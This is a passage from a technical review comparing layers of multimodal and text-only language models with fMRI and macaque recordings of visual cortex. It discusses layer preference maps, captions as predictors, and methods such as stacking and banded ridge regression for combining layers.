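On the map, the best layer for lateral occipital cortex, an intermediate visual area, was like the place area's rather than V1's, although lateral occipital cortex lies between the two. The study grouped V4, another intermediate area, with V1, V2 and V3 as early visual cortex, so V4's own best layer remains unknown.

The result for auditory cortex casts doubt on the researchers' interpretation that the match with lower layers is a sign that these layers capture low-level features. Qwen2.5-VL receives video frames and text but no sound, so none of its layers can represent pitch or loudness. It can predict auditory cortex only because sights and sounds occur together in films, such as when a shot of two people at a bar comes with speech, as it usually does. In this read-out, the lowest layers contain little more than the words of the answer, and words such as "conversation"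 would be enough to make that prediction. Lower layers may match early visual cortex in a similar way, through words such as "snow" or "night" that accompany bright or dark pictures.

Lower layers predict early visual cortex best, which is the opposite of the trend in the rest of the brain. Average predictivity for Qwen2.5-VL rose from the early layers and was highest in middle to late ones. In one analysis, the normalised score was 0.661 for layers 14 and 15 and 0.734 for layers 27 to 29. The researchers also trained regressions on one person and tested them on another, and late layers did better than middle ones in all nine pairs they list. These normalised scores look high partly because the ceiling was low, with a correlation of about 0.4 at most. A score of 0.734 therefore corresponds to a raw correlation of no more than about 0.3.

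Oota and colleagues do not give layer-by-layer scores for early visual cortex, so its preference for lower layers could be strong or slight. They also ran the test on only one film, *Life*. Neighbouring voxels share much of their signal, so a layer that happened to suit the scenes in that film could appear best across a whole region. Participants also watched *Hidden Figures* twice, and repeating the test on that film would be an easy check.

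### A smaller model and a meaningless prompt

The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL produced the same gradient as the 7-billion-parameter version, with lower scores, so model size does not explain the gradient. Because both models come from one family and had similar training, their agreement is weaker evidence that other models would show it.

Oota and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy depends on the instruction's meaning, because the gradient disappeared when they replaced the instruction with hash marks. Such dependence would be odd for a hierarchy of visual processing. A more modest explanation is that hash marks lead to a vague or repetitive answer, so the later layers add little information about the film and the scores stop rising with depth.

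Early visual cortex preferred early layers with both the real instructions and the hash marks. The other regions preferred deeper layers with the real instructions but early layers with the hash marks. The control therefore shows that their preference for deeper layers depends on the text.

### What instruction tuning added

Instruction tuning is further training on examples of instructions and good responses. To measure its effect, Oota and colleagues compared two instruction-tuned models with their earlier versions, which had only general pretraining. All four models received the prompt "Describe the video". The table shows how much the normalised score rose with tuning.

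| Model | Layers 1–10 | Layers 11–20 | Layers 21–29 | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-8B | 0.093 | 0.096 | 0.110 | 0.056 (layer 5) | 0.140 (layer 1) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.177 | 0.156 | 0.139 | 0.088 (layer 29) | 0.207 (layer 1) |

Tuning improved every layer of both models. In Qwen2.5-VL, the gains shrank with depth (rank correlation of −0.77 between layer number and gain). In InternVL, they grew slightly with depth, but the trend was not significant (p = 0.07). Tuning raised Qwen2.5-VL's early layers by about 0.04 more than its late ones, so it cannot have created the late layers' advantage.

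The largest gain in both models came at layer 1. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 transformer layers, so layer 1 of 29 is presumably the embedding layer, and a gain there must come mainly from a different choice of words. Much of the benefit of tuning may therefore come from better descriptions of the clip, which can raise scores at every layer without any change in how the model processes the picture.

Tuning also changed how the model responded to different instructions. In the pretrained Qwen2.5-VL, instructions with similar wording led to similar hidden states, with correlations of 0.69 at layer 5 and 0.78 at layer 25. In the tuned version, the correlations fell to 0.08 and 0.14, and neither was significant. A layer map of a pretrained model may therefore depend more on the wording of the instructions than a map of a tuned model does.

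### Peaks during video games

The game study used a different task and had 32 participants instead of four. Oota and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-VL to list the objects in the game, their positions and any threats or goals, and then to recommend an action. They ran the same analysis on UI-TARS, which its developers had fine-tuned from the related Qwen2-VL to operate computer interfaces and play games.

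The table gives the best of the sampled layers for each group of regions, with the average correlation in brackets. Layer 0 is the embedding layer, so layer 4 here corresponds to layer 5 in the film study.

| Regions | Qwen2.5-VL | UI-TARS |
|---|---|---|
| Early visual | 4 (0.028) | 7 (0.023) |
| Higher visual | 0 and 4 (0.016) | 7 (0.020) |
| Motor planning | 18 (0.067) | 7 and 18 (0.052) |
| Prefrontal | 18 (0.061) | 21 (0.036) |
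| Parietal | 28 (0.025) | 18 (0.015) |

In both models, visual areas peaked at earlier layers than prefrontal and parietal areas. Parietal cortex peaked ten layers after prefrontal cortex in Qwen2.5-VL but three layers before it in UI-TARS. Neither model showed any sign of a progression from early to higher areas within visual cortex.

The correlations are tiny. The highest, 0.067, corresponds to less than half a percent of the variance, and the 0.028 in early visual cortex to less than a tenth of a percent. They are raw values averaged over all the voxels in a region, including those with little signal, so they can't be compared directly with the film study's normalised scores. Still, such small differences are weak evidence for preferring one layer, and Oota and colleagues warn against treating the peaks as proof of a hierarchy.

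Another problem is that the early visual group includes VMV1 to VMV3, three areas on the underside of the brain close to the place area, as well as V1, V2 and V3. VMV1 to VMV3 are also in the higher visual group. They make up the study's lingual region, which was among the best predicted in the whole cortex, so the peak at layer 4 may come more from them than from V1.

The model predicted motor and prefrontal regions more than twice as well as early visual cortex, which is also unusual for a vision-language model. The read-out probably contributed, because the features came from the end of a reply that recommended an action and may contain more about the next move than about the picture. The brain data still included activity related to button presses, so the scores in motor regions may partly reflect the pressing itself.

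### Older video models

Results on layer depth are mixed for video models that do not generate answers. *Multi-modal brain encoding models for multi-modal stimuli* used the same recordings and test film as the film study. It compared five models that take only video or only sound with two that take both: ImageBind, which has a separate encoder for each, and TVLT, which processes them together. According to López-Cardona and colleagues, predictions of brain activity got consistently worse from early to deeper layers, whether or not the model combined video and sound.

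This fall is not comparable to the rise in Qwen2.5-VL's scores, because a video encoder starts from the whole picture, while an answer read-out starts from a few words. Training may also contribute to the fall. TVLT and the video-only model VideoMAE both learn by reconstructing hidden parts of their input, and Yang and colleagues found that the last layer of an image model trained this way matched no visual region. But a decline in the average does not show the order in which regions peak, since early and high-level areas could both decline after peaking at different layers.

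Dong and Toneva (2023), in *Vision-Language Integration in Multimodal Video Transformers (Partially) Aligns with the Brain*, studied what the soundtrack adds at each depth. They used 1,075 clips from *Friends*, each 35 seconds long, and brain recordings from six people. The model, MERLOT Reserve, has separate encoders for images, sound and text, whose outputs feed a joint encoder with 12 layers. They took the features from a mask token at the end of each clip, which stands for missing words or sound that the model has to predict.

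In visual areas, the model predicted brain activity better with pictures and sound than with pictures alone, but only from layer 4 of the joint encoder upwards. The improvement appeared in V1 through V4 and in object, face and place regions. Dong and Toneva point out that the mask token mostly carries information about language. Without the soundtrack, it may therefore be a poor summary of the scene, so the improvement does not mean that V1 processes speech. After inspecting the data, Dong and Toneva also chose a later brain image for visual areas than for language regions, which makes the two sets of results hard to compare.

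After the model was trained further to answer questions about television episodes, its top layers became much better at answering them but worse at predicting activity in language regions. The early and middle layers predicted activity in most of those regions about as well as before. Late layers can evidently become less predictive of brain activity as they adapt to a task, at least when the people in the scanner are only watching.

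*Brain encoding models based on multimodal transformers can transfer* (2023) used BridgeTower, a model that combines images and text, with brain recordings of people watching films and listening to stories. For each test scan, the study chose each voxel's best layer using the other test scans, then scored that layer on the scan left out. This avoided the inflated scores that come from choosing and testing a layer on the same data. López-Cardona and colleagues report that BridgeTower did best at intermediate layers in regions that represent concepts. This result agrees with the film study on high-level regions but doesn't identify a best layer for V1.

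Which region of visual cortex a layer fits depends not only on the layer's depth but also on what the model computes from the film. In *Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex* (2026), a video-generation model's representation of the frames it had received mainly matched lower-order visual cortex, while its representation of the frames it was about to generate mainly matched higher-order areas. The paper also cites a 2025 comparison by Sartzetaki and colleagues, in which modelling change over time improved the match with lower-order areas and training on classification improved the match with higher-order ones.

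### Why the studies disagree about early visual cortex

The film study differs in several ways from the still-image study by Oota and colleagues, in which late layers often predicted early visual cortex best.

| | Still-image study | Film study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | InstructBLIP, mPLUG-Owl, IDEFICS | Qwen2.5-VL for the main map |
| Language model | LLaMA-7B or a version of it | Qwen2.5 |
| Stimulus | Photographs, steady gaze | Films with sound |
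| Instructions | 10, several with short answers | 13, mostly with long answers |
| Read-out | Average over the answer's words | Average over the answer's words |
| Map | One per person | Average over four people |

Averaging over people is the easiest explanation to rule out. It can make a middle layer score best when early layers score best in some people and late layers in others. But if a late layer predicted a voxel better than an early one in each of the four film participants, it would also do so in the average of their scores. At least one of them must therefore have had higher scores for early layers than for late ones in early visual cortex.

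The read-out cannot explain the conflict on its own either, since both studies averaged over the words of the answer. But it may well explain why neither result resembles those from vision encoders. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared vision models and language models with brain activity in people looking at scenes. In vision models, the match with early visual areas was highest in the shallowest layers and then declined. Language models showed no such order. Their match was already present at the first layer, then rose and levelled off, and the first layer's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the final level across models. Text alone therefore produces hardly any visual order by depth. If an answer read-out shows an order, it probably comes from the image information that attention adds to the words, and the depth at which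 this happens may differ between models and tasks.

The instructions are a possible cause, but the evidence is weak. In the film study, early layers best predicted early visual cortex even when the prompt was a string of hash marks. In the game study, adding a prompt raised the correlation in V1 and V2 by a non-significant 0.002, compared with 0.041 in one frontal region. The length of the answers could matter more than their topic. Several questions in the still-image study need only a few words, whereas the film study's sample answers are several sentences long. Averaging over so many words could lose the visual detail that makes late layers useful for predicting V1.

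The stimulus is a stronger candidate explanation, mainly because photographs and films were viewed with different eye movements. Participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset kept their gaze steady, so late layers will predict V1 better if they add information about where things are. People watching a film normally follow the action with their eyes, so a bright window activates different voxels from one moment to the next. Its position in the frame then helps little with prediction unless the regression also includes where the person was looking. What remains predictable in V1 is more general, such as whether a scene is bright or crowded, and the words of the answer may already convey most of that. No study has tested this explanation, but it would lead to late layers predicting V1 best for photographs and lower layers for films in the same model.

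A model can also predict responses to films in visual cortex from sound alone. In Oota and colleagues' film study, Qwen2.5-Omni reached a normalised score of 0.629 in visual regions when given only the video and 0.521 when given only the soundtrack. Evidently, anything that tracks the course of the film, such as a change from dialogue to music, can predict a large part of the response. Such a coarse signal does not depend on visual detail from the late layers.

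The choice of models is an equally plausible explanation. The clearest evidence for early layers comes from Qwen2.5-VL in the film and game studies and from UI-TARS, which belongs to the same family. Qwen2.5-VL passes on many image tokens with their positions, whereas InstructBLIP condenses each image, so attention might bring visual detail into the text tokens at an earlier layer in Qwen2.5-VL. The film study includes layer maps for other models and describes the layered structure as general, but it names the regions and their layers only for Qwen2.5-VL. InstructBLIPVideo would be the most useful of the other models to compare because it is the closest relative of a model in the still-image study. Its V1 scores by layer would show whether the preference for late layers disappears when films replace photographs.

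So far, every change of stimulus has come with a change of model family. To separate their effects, researchers could run Qwen2.5-VL on the Natural Scenes Dataset with the ten instructions and the read-out of the still-image study. If its late layers best predicted V1, the stimulus would be the main cause of the conflict, whereas if its lower layers did, the models would be the cause. Running InstructBLIP on the films as well would show whether both matter. Neither test would require new scanning because the brain data already exist, and the models' weights are public.

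Such a comparison would need scores for every layer in V1 alone, separately for each person, with an estimate of the uncertainty in the difference between early and late layers. Both existing results only describe colours on a map. If the V1 profiles were as flat as the whole-cortex profile in the game study, there would be little conflict to explain. If the stimulus proved to be the cause of the conflict, a further scan could test the role of eye movements by showing people the same film clips twice, once while they look around freely and once while they look at a central dot.

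## Face, body and place regions, and what captions alone predict

Most layer maps of language models show high-level visual cortex as a single region, with face, body and place areas all matching roughly the same depth. In representational similarity analysis, however, the place area can match much later layers than the face and body areas do. A text-only language model given a caption can also predict all three areas' responses to a photograph almost as well as a vision model given the photograph itself. A high score for a deep language-model layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer contains visual detail.

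### Captions in place of photographs

In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) used the 906 photographs that all eight participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset saw at least once. The researchers collected six captions for each photograph, none of which the participants saw. Crowdworkers had written one of the six for COCO, the image collection that supplied the photographs. Five multimodal LLMs (LLaVA-OneVision, Phi-4, Pixtral, Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo) wrote the others when asked for a short, factual description. COCO captions averaged 11 words and mostly named what was in the picture, such as a train on a track in the country. Molmo's captions averaged 37 words, and the one for the same picture also mentioned the colours of the locomotive and tank cars, the rust on the tracks and the power lines.

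Five language models then turned each caption into a vector. BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 were trained mainly to predict missing or upcoming words. Qwen3 Embedding and KaLM Embedding are text embedders, which are language models trained further to give texts with related meanings similar vectors. The researchers describe all five as text-only, but KaLM Embedding is based on Gemma 3, whose larger versions were also trained on images. This probably matters little, since Qwen3 Embedding is based on a text-only model and gave similar results.

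Bavaresco and colleagues fitted a ridge regression from every model layer to every voxel in the face, body and place regions and kept each voxel's best layer. They did this for models given captions and for six vision models given the photographs. With COCO captions and Qwen3 Embedding, the average correlation was about 0.34 in body regions, 0.32 in place regions and 0.29 in face regions. The researchers attribute these differences to noise in the brain data. The best machine-written captions raised the correlations to 0.37, 0.36 and 0.31, and the vision models did only slightly better than that.

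Longer and more detailed captions generally gave better predictions, but COCO captions were also at a disadvantage because any one crowdworker's description is noisy. When the researchers averaged the vectors of all five COCO captions for a photograph, the predictions became about as good as those from one machine-written caption. The two text embedders outperformed the other three language models across caption types.

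Captions do much worse in early visual cortex. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (Conwell, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 vision-only models, 10 vision-language models such as CLIP, and 16 language models on the 1,000 shared photographs. The brain data came from the four people who completed the Natural Scenes Dataset and from six macaques with electrodes in V1 or inferotemporal cortex, the macaque's high-level visual cortex. The table gives the average correlation for each kind of model at its best layer.

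| Brain area | Vision-only, from images | Vision-language, from images | Language, from captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human high-level visual cortex | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.332 |
| Human early visual cortex | 0.335 | 0.333 | 0.178 |
| Macaque inferotemporal cortex | 0.441 | 0.415 | 0.338 |
| Macaque V1 (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.348 | 0.107 |

Captions reached 91% of the vision-only score in human high-level cortex, but only 53% in early visual cortex. The low score in early visual cortex shows that having many features isn't enough for language models to predict everything well.

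Human judgments support the result for high-level cortex. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2026), people judged how similar photographs, or sentences describing them, were to one another. Both sets of judgments correlated with responses in much the same mid- and high-level visual areas of the eight Natural Scenes Dataset participants, peaking at 0.363 for photographs and 0.353 for sentences.

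### Middle layers for faces and bodies, late layers for places

Bavaresco and colleagues measured how well different layers of the two text embedders matched the brain. In the regressions, the face, body and place regions had similar profiles across layers, so the researchers averaged them. In the representational similarity analysis, the match with face and body regions rose through the middle layers and then fell, while the match with the place region stayed low through the early and middle layers and rose steeply near the end.

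| Model | Number of layers | Regression, all three regions | Similarity, face and body regions | Similarity, place region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding | 36 | 26–29 | 24 | 31 |
| KaLM Embedding | 48 | 31–35 | 24–34 | 46 |

The layers that best matched face and body regions matched the place region very poorly, and vice versa. This split may not be specific to text, since Bavaresco and colleagues cite an earlier study in which image networks matched the fusiform face area at depths where their correlation with the occipital place area was negative.

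To find out what changes at these depths, the researchers estimated each layer's intrinsic dimensionality, which is roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe how its vectors vary. Other research on language models links a peak in intrinsic dimensionality to the emergence of abstract information about grammar and meaning. In both embedders, the regression scores and the match with face and body regions were highest just after the last such peak. The match with the place region was highest well after it, so whatever brings the late layers closer to that region probably develops later than basic sentence meaning. However, this evidence is only the relative position of peaks in two models, and it doesn't show what information makes the late layers match the place region better.

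### Why regression and similarity favour different layers

Representational similarity analysis fits no weights, so the features that vary most between captions dominate the comparison. Ridge regression does fit weights, so it can still use a feature that varies little.

Take an invented layer with two independent features. Feature $a$ represents how prominent people are in the scene, and feature $b$ represents how open the space is. The squared distance between two captions is

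$$d^2 = (a-a')^2 + (b-b')^2$$

Suppose that the place region's activity depends only on openness. If both features follow a normal distribution with variances $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$, the correlation between the layer's squared distances and the region's is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^4 + \sigma_b^4}}$$

The similarity score is 0.11 at a middle layer with $\sigma_a^2 = 9$ and $\sigma_b^2 = 1$, and 0.99 at a late layer with the two variances swapped. A regression with a weak penalty would predict the region perfectly from either layer, because both layers encode openness. The similarity score would therefore rise steeply between the two layers even though they contain the same information about the place region.

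Something like this could explain why KaLM's regression scores peaked at layers 31 to 35 while its similarity to the place region peaked at layer 46. The information that predicts place voxels would already be present in the middle layers, and the last layers would only make it more prominent. Layer preference maps use regression, so a map of these two models would probably show similar best layers for face, body and place regions and miss the split.

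The two measures also ranked captions differently in the place region. Molmo's long descriptions gave the best regression scores there, but with Qwen3 Embedding they matched the region's similarity structure less well than the short COCO captions did. Additional details, such as the colour of a train, give the regression more information, but they also make the vectors less similar for scenes that the place region may represent similarly.

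### Nouns or whole sentences

*High-level visual representations in the human brain* (Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether captions predict visual cortex simply because they list the objects in a picture. The study used MPNet, another text embedder, and representational similarity analysis of the Natural Scenes Dataset. Vectors for full captions matched the ventral, lateral and parietal parts of visual cortex significantly better than vectors for the captions' nouns alone, their verbs alone or a list of the object categories in the picture. In early visual cortex, nouns alone did about as well as full captions.

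Full captions also predicted visual cortex responses better than an average of vectors for the individual words. Doerig and colleagues conclude that the language model's ability to integrate information across the caption is important. For example, a model can represent "bat" differently next to "pitcher" than next to "cave", while averaging uses the same vector for "bat" in both cases.

Word order, by contrast, hardly mattered. When the researchers scrambled the captions, the new vectors correlated with the originals at 0.91 on average and matched the brain about equally well. MPNet may have recovered the original meaning from the scrambled words, which is easy for short captions. The result therefore rules out a large role for grammar in this model's score, but not in how the brain distinguishes a picture of a dog chasing a man from one of a man chasing a dog.

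Part of the full captions' advantage over single words may come from MPNet's training. Its developers had trained this version to give similar vectors to different COCO captions of the same photograph, and the Natural Scenes Dataset takes its photographs from COCO. Full captions therefore resembled the training data more closely than isolated words did. The training also gave this text-only model indirect information about which descriptions fit the same picture.

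Bavaresco and colleagues instead cite the study by Doerig and colleagues, along with an earlier one in which Conwell and others manipulated the syntax of captions, as showing that word meanings account for most of the prediction. The two readings are partly compatible. If scrambled captions predict as well as intact ones, the full caption's advantage over nouns must come mainly from its other words and from how the words affect one another's meaning, and little from sentence structure.

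The importance of nouns relative to other words for prediction also depends on the region. *Language model prediction of visual cortex responses to dynamic social scenes* (2024) used three-second clips of people interacting with objects and each other, and removed selected parts of speech from the clips' captions. Nouns alone predicted responses in ventral visual cortex well. In lateral visual cortex, verbs mattered as much as nouns, and language models predicted responses better than vision models. Photographs of everyday scenes contain less action than these clips, so studies that use photographs may underestimate the role of verbs.

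### Scene descriptions and visual detail

These results affect how to interpret layer scores in a multimodal LLM. In the still-image study by Oota and colleagues, InstructBLIP's features predicted face, body and place areas best when they came from a description of the photograph, which is in effect a caption. The high scores in place regions could therefore come largely from information that a text-only model would also get from the same sentence. Similarly, a late layer could predict the face area well just by representing that there is a person in the picture.

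The brain's response nevertheless contains information that captions lack. Doerig and colleagues trained a convolutional network to predict a caption's MPNet vector from the photograph. The network's last layer matched brain activity significantly better than the caption vectors themselves did. The researchers suggest that this layer retained visual information that captions rarely mention, such as the positions of objects. The network's early layers matched lower visual areas better and its later layers matched higher ones better, which is the usual order, even though the training target came from language.

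Conwell and colleagues measured how much vision and language models overlap in predicting human high-level visual cortex. Their predictors were macaque brain activity, the best vision-only model and the best language model, tested alone and in combination. Of the variance that the three explained together, 46.6% was common to all of them. The vision and language models each explained another 26.7% that the other did not. The vision model shared 8.3% with the macaque data and explained 18.4% on its own, while the language model shared 12.1% and explained 14.6% on its own.

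More than a quarter of the explained variance was therefore available from the image but not from the caption. That share may be somewhat too high, because two imperfect estimates of the same property can predict better together than either does alone. A similar analysis would make layer maps more informative. For each layer $\ell$ of a multimodal LLM, researchers could calculate

$$\Delta R^2_\ell = R^2_{\text{caption}+\ell} - R^2_{\text{caption}}$$

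where the caption's vector comes from a text-only model. If a layer predicted the place area well but added almost nothing to the caption, its score would be no evidence of visual detail.

### Macaques and stroke patients

Captions predicted macaque inferotemporal cortex with a correlation of 0.338, slightly above the human value, even though macaques have no language. Language models that predicted human cortex better also tended to predict macaque cortex better, with a rank correlation of 0.64. These results make it less likely that captions predict high-level visual cortex because language shapes it, as some researchers have suggested. Conwell and colleagues conclude that both kinds of model learn the structure of the visual world, language models from descriptions and vision models from images.

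The macaque results also help address Doerig and colleagues' concern that the human participants may have silently described the photographs to themselves to remember them for the recognition task. Macaques cannot have done so, and captions still predicted their brain activity.

A small role for language remains possible. The gap between vision-only models and captions was 0.103 in macaques but only 0.033 in humans. Language could have narrowed the human gap, but so could the difference in recording methods. The human fMRI data include later activity and feedback, which the macaque electrode recordings mostly miss because they covered only the first 150 milliseconds.

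Evidence from patients suggests a larger role for language. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models*, studied 33 stroke patients. CLIP matched ventral occipitotemporal cortex, which includes the face and place areas, less well in patients with weaker connections between visual and language regions. The researchers conclude that language modulates human visual perception. Their result concerns CLIP's representation of images, whereas the macaque result concerns text-only models, so both conclusions could be right. Language may alter human visual cortex somewhat, while most of what captions predict there would exist without it.

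### A route for scenes and a route for people

The differences between place and body regions may belong to a larger division of visual cortex. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025) used representational similarity analysis to look for this division in the Natural Scenes Dataset. They divided the cortex into parcels and measured which photographs produced similar responses in each parcel, then compared each parcel in one person with every parcel in the others. Their paper, *Convergent Transformations of Visual Representation in Brains and Models*, reports the same research that the previous section cited under its other title, *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*.

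The strongest similarities formed two routes out of early visual cortex. A medial-ventral route led to parahippocampal areas that respond to scene layout. A lateral-dorsal route led to areas around the motion area MT and the temporoparietal junction, which process bodies, movement and social information. The parcel that contains the fusiform face area lay between the two routes and helped connect them, so the face area does not clearly belong to either.

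In vision models, the best-matching layers ran from the shallowest in early visual cortex to the deepest in the lateral areas. The scene areas were moderately similar to a broad range of layers, so several depths may match the place area almost equally well, and reporting a single best layer for it can be misleading. The researchers derived the two routes from the brain data alone but used the best-matching depth to choose the direction of the arrows along them, so that direction is not independent evidence for the hierarchy hypothesis.

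Language models given captions showed no such order and matched only the lateral areas, where they did better than vision models. Their similarity to early visual and scene areas was mostly negative. The rise and plateau described in the previous section come from the lateral areas.

People and animals account for much of the similarity between participants in the lateral areas. They appeared in 65.3% of the photographs, and the main dimension of the lateral areas' responses separated these photographs from the rest. When the researchers removed that dimension, similarity fell by 30.4% in the lateral areas but by only 3.7% in the scene areas. Similarity in the lateral areas also fell sharply when the researchers analysed only photographs without people or animals.

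Whether the routes appear also depends on the images. Both appeared in BOLD5000, which contains similar everyday scenes, but not in a dataset of single objects with little background, where neither the scene areas nor the lateral areas stood out. A layer map based on pictures of objects may therefore miss a difference between place and body regions that everyday scenes would reveal.

The negative match between language models and scene areas seems to contradict the late rise that Bavaresco and colleagues found in the place region. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla note that their result differs from those of models trained on sentence similarity, and this difference in training probably explains much of the conflict. Text embedders learn to place texts with related meanings close together, which may include descriptions of similar settings, such as two kitchens with different people in them.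 Models trained only to predict the next word are less likely to do so. If this is right, the late peak for places results from the embedders' additional training and may be absent from the language model inside a multimodal LLM. Comparing Qwen3 Embedding with the original Qwen3 layer by layer would test this.

The order of the regions also differs between the two kinds of model. In vision models, the lateral areas near the body area match the deepest layers, while the scene areas match layers at a wide range of depths. In the text embedders, the place region matches the deepest layers and the body region matches earlier ones. A later best layer for one of these regions is therefore not evidence that the region comes later in visual processing.

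Language models also have their clearest advantage in body regions. Conwell and colleagues found that they predicted the extrastriate body area slightly better than vision models did, possibly because captions describe how people and objects relate. The advantage may also reflect weak vision models. In the Vision Sciences Society session *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2* (2026), Wang and colleagues reported testing 126 encoding models on eight fMRI datasets and 20 earlier experiments. The body area was harder to model than the face or place area. A version of CLIP that consistently ranked among the best predictors reproduced none of the experimental findings specific to the body area, so even a layer that predicts this area well may not capture what distinguishes it from its neighbours.

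## Combining all layers instead of choosing one

A layer preference map assigns each voxel to one layer, although another layer may predict it almost as well. Researchers can instead combine all the layers in one prediction and estimate how much each contributes. *MIRAGE* (Gokce, AlKhamissi and Schrimpf, 2026) did this with a multimodal LLM and brain recordings of people watching films. Its visual information came mostly from the language model's middle layers. The layer weights apply to the whole cortex, so they do not show which layer best predicts V1.

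### Why one layer may be the wrong unit

Choosing the single best layer for each voxel is unreliable when neighbouring layers predict about equally well. It also ignores the possibility that layers complement each other, as *A finer mapping of convolutional neural network layers to the visual cortex* points out. For example, a voxel in the place area might respond both to long straight edges and to indoor scenes. An early layer could predict the first part of its response and a late layer the second, but a map of best layers would show only one of these layers.

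When a network's layers differ in width, the width can also affect which layer scores highest. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), a late layer with 512 numbers matched V1 best in an untrained network, scoring 0.102 compared with 0.053 for the first layer. The paper attributes this to the compression into 512 numbers and recommends assigning layers to regions in advance. That avoids selecting a misleading layer, but it assumes the order of layers across regions that a layer map is supposed to test.

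### Averages and separate penalties

The simplest alternative is to average the hidden states of several layers and fit one regression to the result. Gokce and colleagues compared their learned weights with two such averages, one over the layers between 50% and 75% of the model's depth and one over those from 75% to 100%. Such an average gives more weight to what earlier layers add, because each hidden state includes what all the layers before it added. For example, an average over layers 25 to 36 contains all of what layer 25 adds, but only a twelfth of what layer 36 adds.

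Banded ridge regression keeps the layers apart. It fits all of them together but gives each layer its own penalty $\alpha_\ell$:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W}\; \Big\lVert Y - \sum_{\ell} Z_\ell W_\ell \Big\rVert^2 + \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell \lVert W_\ell \rVert^2$$

Here $Z_\ell$ holds the features of layer $\ell$ and $W_\ell$ their weights. If a layer doesn't help predict a voxel, cross-validation selects a large penalty for it, which shrinks its weights almost to zero and effectively removes it. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* explains that, given three correlated sets of features, the method can divide the prediction among all three or drop the redundant ones. A dropped layer may therefore contain the same information as one that remains, as in the maps of Yang and colleagues.

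Finding the penalties is the difficult part. Once they are set, researchers can divide each layer's features by $\sqrt{\alpha_\ell}$ and run an ordinary ridge regression with a penalty of 1. *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* (2026) used this method with 18 candidate penalties and at most two groups of features, so it could test all 324 combinations for every voxel. With 33 layers, the same 18 candidates would give about $10^{41}$ combinations, so researchers have to search more selectively or combine the layers into a few groups.

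### Stacking separate predictions

Stacking starts from the regressions that a layer map already requires. Lin, Naselaris and colleagues (2024), in *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps*, fitted one ridge regression per layer and then combined the predictions for each voxel:

$$\hat{y}_v = \sum_{\ell} a_{v,\ell}\, \hat{y}_{v,\ell}, \qquad a_{v,\ell} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{\ell} a_{v,\ell} = 1$$

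They chose the weights $a_{v,\ell}$ that minimized squared error on parts of the training data held out from the regressions. This error depends on how accurate each layer's predictions are and on whether the prediction errors are correlated across layers.

A low stacking weight can mean that a layer is redundant rather than uninformative. Suppose a voxel's responses have a variance of 1, and layers 8 and 24 predict them with mean squared errors of 0.80 and 0.84. If the average product of the two layers' errors is 0.70, the best weights are 0.58 for layer 8 and 0.42 for layer 24, and the combined error falls to 0.76. If the average product is 0.79, as it might be for neighbouring layers, the weights are 0.83 and 0.17, and the error stays at about 0.80. At 0.81, layer 8 gets all the weight, even though layer 24 is nearly as accurate.

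Lin and colleagues tested stacking on the Natural Scenes Dataset with seven layers of AlexNet. Stacking always did better than the best single layer in the 2,000 best-predicted voxels of one participant. A ridge regression on all seven layers with a single penalty often did worse than the best single layer, probably because it had too many features for the amount of data.

They also drew two maps for each person, one coloured by each voxel's best single layer and the other by the layer with the largest stacking weight. Both showed early layers in V1 and V2 and late layers in the face and place regions. The best-layer map was grainier, with isolated voxels in high-level cortex assigned to AlexNet's first two layers. These voxels mostly disappeared from the stacked map, although stacking does nothing to make neighbouring voxels agree. This suggests that much of the graininess in best-layer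 maps is noise.

Lin and colleagues also proposed giving each voxel a range of layers. They add layers from the bottom up until the stacked prediction explains 95% as much variance as all the layers together, and the last layer added is the upper end of the range. Adding layers from the top down gives the lower end. If all layers predicted a voxel equally well, the bottom-up search would stop at the first layer and the top-down search at the last, so the upper end would be below the lower end. That reversal would be a clear sign that the voxel has no preferred depth, whereas a best-layer map would still assign it a layer.

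Weighting the layers can still reveal the hierarchy. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* also fitted layer weights for each region, and earlier layers received stronger weights in V1. However, these results come from vision networks, and stacking has not yet resolved the conflicting findings about V1 in the language-model layers of multimodal LLMs.

### Learned attention over layers

With banded ridge and stacking, a voxel's layer weights are the same for every image. Learned attention lets them change with the input. At each moment $t$ of a film, two learned matrices turn the hidden state of layer $\ell$ into a key $k_{\ell,t}$ and a value $v_{\ell,t}$. A learned vector $q$, called a query, determines the weights:

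$$\pi_{t,\ell} = \frac{\exp\!\big(q^{\top} k_{\ell,t}/\sqrt{d}\big)}{\sum_{m=1}^{L} \exp\!\big(q^{\top} k_{m,t}/\sqrt{d}\big)}, \qquad a_t = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \pi_{t,\ell}\, v_{\ell,t}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query, and the weights $\pi_{t,\ell}$ add up to 1 across the $L$ layers. The table gives an invented example with four layers. The score is $q^{\top}k_{\ell,t}/\sqrt{d}$, and the last two columns cover only one entry of each value vector.

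| Layer | Score | Exponential of score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| 15 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 27 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.76 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 40 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Total | | 26.52 | 1.00 | | 0.28 |

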